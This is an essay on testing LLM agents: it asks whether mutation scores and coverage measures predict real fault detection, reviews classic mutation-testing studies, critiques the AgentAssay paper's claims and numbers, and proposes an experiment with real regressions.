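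Comparing traces can also count harmless changes as kills. If a tool is renamed but works as before, a call to it may still differ from the original call in the trace. Tests could kill all 45 renamed-tool mutants without showing that any customer would have noticed a problem.

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might give different results. It could follow handoffs more reliably, which would reduce false kills. It might also be less likely to use a tool outside its job, in which case ordinary tests would miss more of the relaxed restrictions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if a model never made a forbidden call unprompted, the three smaller suites would score zero on this criterion. A customer or an attacker could still exploit the faulty permission.

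All ten workflows use OpenAI's Agents SDK, and most are demonstrations or research projects, so the exact scores may not apply to other toolkits or to large commercial systems.

### What a team can take from the results

The experiment gives good evidence that tests of normal tasks can miss permissions an agent shouldn't have, and that a suite can detect a broken tool only by calling it. Both conclusions follow from how the faults work and don't depend on the full suite's perfect score. The experiment doesn't show that real test suites miss half of such faults, or that teams need to test every forbidden link with a live model.

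A mock can test for many of these faults without calling a model. A scripted reply can make the FAQ agent request `update_seat`, and an assertion can check that the harness blocks the call. This test kills the relaxed-restriction mutant every time, whatever the live model would have done. In the ten workflows, 248 such tests would cover every forbidden link.

A team still needs live runs to find out whether the FAQ agent would try to change a seat, or what it would do without its instructions. The team could reserve live runs for tools that can do real damage, such as ones that send money or change bookings.

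## Do higher scores mean that more real faults are found?

The workflow study measured how many deliberately introduced faults each test suite found. Such scores are useful only if suites with higher scores also find more of the faults that developers and model updates introduce by accident.

In ordinary software, test suites with higher scores tend to find more faults, and mutation scores are a better guide than coverage. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes simply from having more tests. For LLM agents, the link is still mostly an assumption. *AgentAssay* contains a formal argument for it, but the argument relies on doubtful premises that the paper's experiments don't test.

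### Coverage and the number of tests

Adding a test can both raise coverage and expose a fault, so larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) controlled for size by comparing suites with the same number of tests. They randomly drew 31,000 suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 suites at each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 tests). They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

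They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size, it was always lower. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell almost to zero.

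They also divided the number of mutants each suite killed by the number it reached, to see how carefully the tests check the code they run. For example, a suite that reaches 50% of the mutants and kills 80% of those kills 40% overall. A suite that reaches 60% and kills 70% of those kills slightly more overall, 42%, but checks the code it runs less carefully. When suite size was fixed, coverage generally had only a low correlation with this measure of effectiveness.

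Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Statement coverage, branch coverage and a criterion that requires every combination of conditions ranked the suites in nearly the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the aviation requirement for MC/DC may therefore add expense without improving quality. Their evidence is thin, because their random suites rarely reached very high coverage and the aviation rule requires full coverage. Some earlier studies found that coverage starts to matter only when it is nearly complete.

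Another weakness is that Inozemtseva and Holmes counted as equivalent every mutant that the developers' full suite missed, which removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI. The figures for HSQLDB, a database, look odd because its full suite ran only 27% of the statements but killed 99.6% of the mutants. This is possible only if nearly all the mutants were in that 27%.

Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, reached a conclusion more favourable to coverage. They compared about 250 Java projects, reasoning that developers usually have only one suite to judge. Statement coverage predicted mutation kills better than branch or path coverage did, and adding suite size to the model didn't improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes object that size may have added nothing only because it is correlated with coverage, which the model already included.

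Both results can be right. A project with 20% coverage probably has a worse suite than a project with 90%. But a developer choosing between two 100-test suites for the same program can't assume that the one with slightly higher coverage is better.

### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Both of these studies used mutants in place of real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked whether that is reasonable. The researchers searched the histories of five Java programs for bug fixes, found 1,179 candidates, and kept 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes.

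For each fault, the study compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes the fault. If mutants are good stand-ins for real faults, the suite with that test should also kill more mutants. Some faults had several such tests, which gave 480 comparisons.

| Effect of the new test on statement coverage | Comparisons | Mutation score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rose | 222 | 209 (94%) |
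| Coverage stayed the same | 258 | 153 (59%) |

73% of the faults had a test that killed at least one additional mutant. Just and colleagues call these faults *coupled* to mutants. But a test that reaches new code will usually kill some mutants there whether or not it exposes a fault, so the bottom row is the better evidence.

In that row, the new test killed only two more mutants on average. The study used about 230,000 mutants, or roughly 640 per fault, so two more kills would raise a typical score by about 0.3 percentage points. A team that looks only at the total score could easily overlook the difference between a suite that catches a serious bug and one that misses it.

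For the other 95 faults, the new tests killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that stronger or new mutation operators could imitate 32 of these, but they saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of the 63, the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had to change or replace it. In another case, the program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and testing whether the product was zero. With large numbers, the product can overflow to zero even when neither number is zero.

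Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 182 of the 194 faults they could analyse, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than the suites that missed it. This comparison counted only mutants in code that both suites ran, so coverage doesn't explain the result. In four of the five programs, mutation scores also correlated significantly more strongly with fault detection than statement coverage did.

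Most mutants may be unrelated to any real fault, even if most faults have a related mutant. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, based on how many tests failed and why, and found that only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. Others might resemble faults that nobody has made yet, but much of a mutation score may have little to do with the bugs a program has actually had.

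### Is it fair to hold size constant?

In 2018, Mike Papadakis and others applied the equal-size method to 231 real faults from the collection that Just and colleagues had used. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew 10,000 suites of random size and 10,000 of fixed sizes. When they ignored size, mutation scores correlated moderately to strongly with fault detection. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was negligible to weak. They concluded that size is a confounding variable, meaning that it affects both the score and the number of faults found.

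Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) reject this conclusion in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They include a co-author of each of the three 2014 studies. They argue that suite size is not a confounding variable and that experimenters shouldn't manipulate it by sorting suites into unrealistic groups of equal size. Large suites with low scores and small suites with high scores hardly exist in practice.

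This objection is reasonable because a developer who wants to cover an untested branch normally writes another test, so coverage helps partly by making the suite larger. Random suites of equal size also tend to have similar scores, which leaves little variation with which to detect a correlation.

Chen and colleagues built some suites by adding tests until they had killed every mutant that the available tests could kill, and others by adding tests until they reached full coverage. The mutation-based suites found more faults but were also much larger. To know whether mutants are better targets, a researcher has to compare these suites with suites of the same size chosen by coverage or at random. This comparison matters more for agents, because one test may need dozens or hundreds of paid runs.

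### Does wider agent coverage find more faults?

Evidence from ordinary software applies fairly directly to an agent's harness. HarnessTester raised harness coverage more than competing tools and also found more historical bugs, but this result compares tools rather than the scores of many test suites. Neuron coverage has been a poor guide to faults. *AgentAssay* makes the most explicit claims about tools, paths and prompts.

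Varun Pratap Bhardwaj states that if one test suite scores at least as high as another on all five of his coverage measures, it should find at least as many faults on average. This assumes that the faults are distributed in a suitably regular way, a condition he calls mild but doesn't define.

That condition matters a lot. Suppose the refund agent starts paying large refunds without approval. One test suite calls every tool, visits many states and tries refunds at both limits of the refund tool, but a manager has approved every large refund in it. A smaller suite contains one request, for an unapproved refund of 150 dollars. The first suite can score higher on every measure, but only the second can expose the fault. If most faults were broken tools, the first suite would be better.

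A further problem is that an extra run can lower the estimate of path coverage. In the earlier example, repeating a known path reduced the estimate from 57% to 40%, and the other four measures could easily stay the same. By Bhardwaj's claim, the first 40 runs should then find at least as many faults as all 41. That is true only if the extra run never exposes a new fault, which is a strange assumption for an agent that fails intermittently.

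Bhardwaj says his experiments support the claim, but the results he refers to are token counts, costs and response times. They include no coverage scores or counts of faults found.

### The mutation adequacy theorem

*AgentAssay* also contains a theorem about *regressions*, changes that make an agent worse. It gives a minimum probability that a suite detects one:

P(detection) ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

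Here τ is the mutation score, δ is the size of the regression's effect on behaviour, and δ₀ is the average effect of a single mutation. With a mutation score of 80%, the guarantee is 51% for a regression as large as one average mutation and 76% for one three times as large, and it never exceeds 80%, however large the regression.

The proof has four steps:

1. Treat the regression as a chain of L simple mutations, where L is at least δ/δ₀.
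2. Assume that the suite misses the regression only if it would miss every mutation in the chain.
3. Take the chance of missing each mutation to be at most 1 − τ.
4. Assume that the misses are independent, so that the chance of missing all of them is at most (1 − τ)ᴸ.

For three mutations and a score of 80%, the last step gives 0.2³, or 0.8%. The published formula is looser, so the problem is not in the algebra.

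The assumption that a chain of AgentAssay's mutations can reproduce every regression is a strong one. The original coupling effect is that tests for simple faults also detect most complex ones, which doesn't require every complex fault to be a combination of mutations from a particular list. None of AgentAssay's operators adds a tool or changes a handoff. If a new tool distracts the refund agent, or a developer sends customers to the wrong specialist, there may be no chain that reproduces the regression.

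One fault can also hide another. Suppose a suite's only test checks that the agent never sends money before the customer confirms. The test kills a mutant that lacks the confirmation rule. But if a developer mistakenly removes both the rule and the refund tool, the agent can't send money at all, so the test passes and the suite misses both faults.

Independence is even less realistic, because a gap in a suite usually affects several related mutants. Suppose a suite kills eight of ten mutants and misses two because no test includes a refund request. If a regression combines those two mutants, the chance of a miss is at most 0.2², or 4%, according to the proof, but the suite will actually miss it every time.

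Bhardwaj gives no value for δ₀, so a team can't calculate the guarantee for its own agent. He acknowledges that nobody has validated the coupling effect for agent mutations at scale, but says that his experiments provide initial evidence. He reports no kills or mutation scores, so it is unclear what that evidence is.

### What does 86% power mean if nothing changed?

The main experimental result in *AgentAssay* is the 86% detection power of its behavioural fingerprints, which compare two groups of runs. Bhardwaj injected no faults and doesn't say which runs he compared, so it is unclear what the 86% means. If both groups came from the same unchanged agent, it is a false-alarm rate, far above the intended 5%. If the groups came from different models, the differences were real but much easier to detect than an agent starting to skip a confirmation. Mistral-Large-3 averaged 561 tokens per run,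 while Llama-4-Maverick averaged 106.

Bhardwaj could have measured the false-alarm rate by splitting each unchanged agent's runs into two random halves and comparing them.

Other numbers add to the doubt. Fingerprints have a power of 86% in the main table but 79% in a figure caption. The complete system has a power of 94% in the table and 98% in the text, supposedly without any new runs of the agent. That can't be the power to detect a regression in a new version, because no traces of that version would exist yet. Bhardwaj makes the same point when he explains which tests can use stored traces.

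The reported numbers of runs are also hard to reconcile. The comparison covers ten pairings of a model and a task, with 25 repetitions of each method per pairing. The basic method reportedly averaged 100 runs per repetition, and three others averaged 20 to 22 each. That comes to about 40,000 runs, but the whole study reports 7,605. Either the repetitions shared many runs, in which case they were not independent, contrary to Bhardwaj's description, or one of the totals is wrong.

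Bhardwaj's planned experiments with induced regressions could show how often fingerprints detect a known change. They would be weaker evidence for mutation scores, because an induced regression is a kind of mutant.

### Which agent failures have a matching mutant?

If mutants resembled the failures agents have in use, we would have some reason to trust the scores without a direct experiment. Researchers have begun to catalogue these failures. Huo and colleagues mention *MAST*, a catalogue of failures in the traces of multi-agent systems, and *MAS-FIRE*, which classifies faults in such systems. They say that no single classification yet covers tools, memory, communication between agents, security and how faults spread.

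The table compares some typical failures, several of them from the studies described earlier, with the closest available mutant.

| What the agent does | Closest mutant | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a booking without asking for confirmation | Delete the confirmation rule | Good |
| Answers a question that it should hand to a specialist | Remove the handoff | Good |
| Calls a tool meant for another agent | Relax a restriction | Good |
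| Presents outdated tool data as current | Alter the tool's result | Good |
| Searches the web when a customer says "Hello" | Make a tool description misleading | Partial |
| Forgets something the customer said earlier | Cut off part of the conversation | Partial |
| Stops with the task half done | Lower the harness's limit on steps | Partial |
| Misunderstands a request and builds on the mistake | Use a weaker model | Poor |
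| Repeats the same steps without progress | Use a weaker model | Poor |

The good matches mostly imitate mistakes a developer could make, such as a missing rule or a wrong permission. The failures at the bottom can happen even when every instruction, tool and handoff is correct. Switching to a weaker model may make them more common, but it also changes many other things, so a kill wouldn't show that the tests can detect faulty reasoning. Lowering the step limit makes the harness stop the agent, whereas in the real failure the agent may wrongly decide that it has finished.

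Even if mutants look unlike real faults, higher mutation scores may still mean that more real faults are found. According to *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies*, mutation testing only requires the two to change behaviour in related ways, so that tests which detect the mutants also detect the faults. For example, a test that checks whether the customer confirmed a refund will fail if the confirmation rule is missing, or if the rule is present but the agent finds a reason not to follow it.

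This works best when the failure ends in an action that a test can check, and when the test creates the conditions for the failure. Long tasks make that difficult. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing software issues often take more than 40 steps, and that one early mistake can affect everything after it. A two-message test could kill the mutant that lacks the confirmation rule but miss an agent that forgets the rule after 40 steps.

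Testers could imitate faulty reasoning more directly by taking a recorded run, replacing one of the model's replies with a plausible mistake, and letting the live agent continue. For example, they could insert a false claim that a manager has approved the refund. If the agent then sends the money and the tests still pass, the tests would probably miss the same mistake in real use. Such mutants would need their own validation, since the model may not tend to make the mistakes that testers invent.

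### An experiment that could settle it

The direct way to find out whether the scores are useful is to compare them with the detection of real regressions. The method of Just and colleagues is a good starting point, with some changes for agents:

1. Collect real regressions from the histories of many agents, including edits to prompts, tools and handoffs, and model updates where the provider still offers both versions. Keep only those for which repeated runs confirm that the agent got worse.
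2. For each agent, assemble a large pool of tests, including some that can detect the regressions. The people who choose suites from this pool should not know what the regressions are.
3. Build many suites with the same number of tests and runs. Choose some for high coverage, some for high mutation scores and some at random.
4. Calculate every score on the good version of the agent, and run unchanged copies as a control for false kills.
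5. Count how many of the regressions each suite detects, using the same false-alarm rate for all suites.

Equal sizes make sense here because the experiment is about how to spend a fixed budget. To answer the objection from Chen and colleagues, the researchers should also build suites as a developer would, by adding tests that meet uncovered obligations or kill surviving mutants. They should then compare these suites with random suites that cost the same.

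The researchers could run each test separately and then assemble suites from the recorded results, so thousands of suites would need no more runs than a few. With 100 regressions, 50 tests per regression and 19 runs of each test on each of the two versions, the experiment would take 190,000 runs. That is enough to detect a fall in a test's pass rate from 90% to 50%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 2.15 million runs, which would cost about $6,500 at the 0.3 cents per run in AgentAssay's experiments, but almost $11 million at $5 per run. The mutation scores would need further runs.

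If the suites chosen for their scores detect more regressions than random suites of the same cost, teams will have a good reason to use the scores. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on more tests or more runs. The researchers should report the result separately for each kind of regression, because a score that predicts how well a suite detects deleted instructions may not predict how well it detects faulty reasoning.
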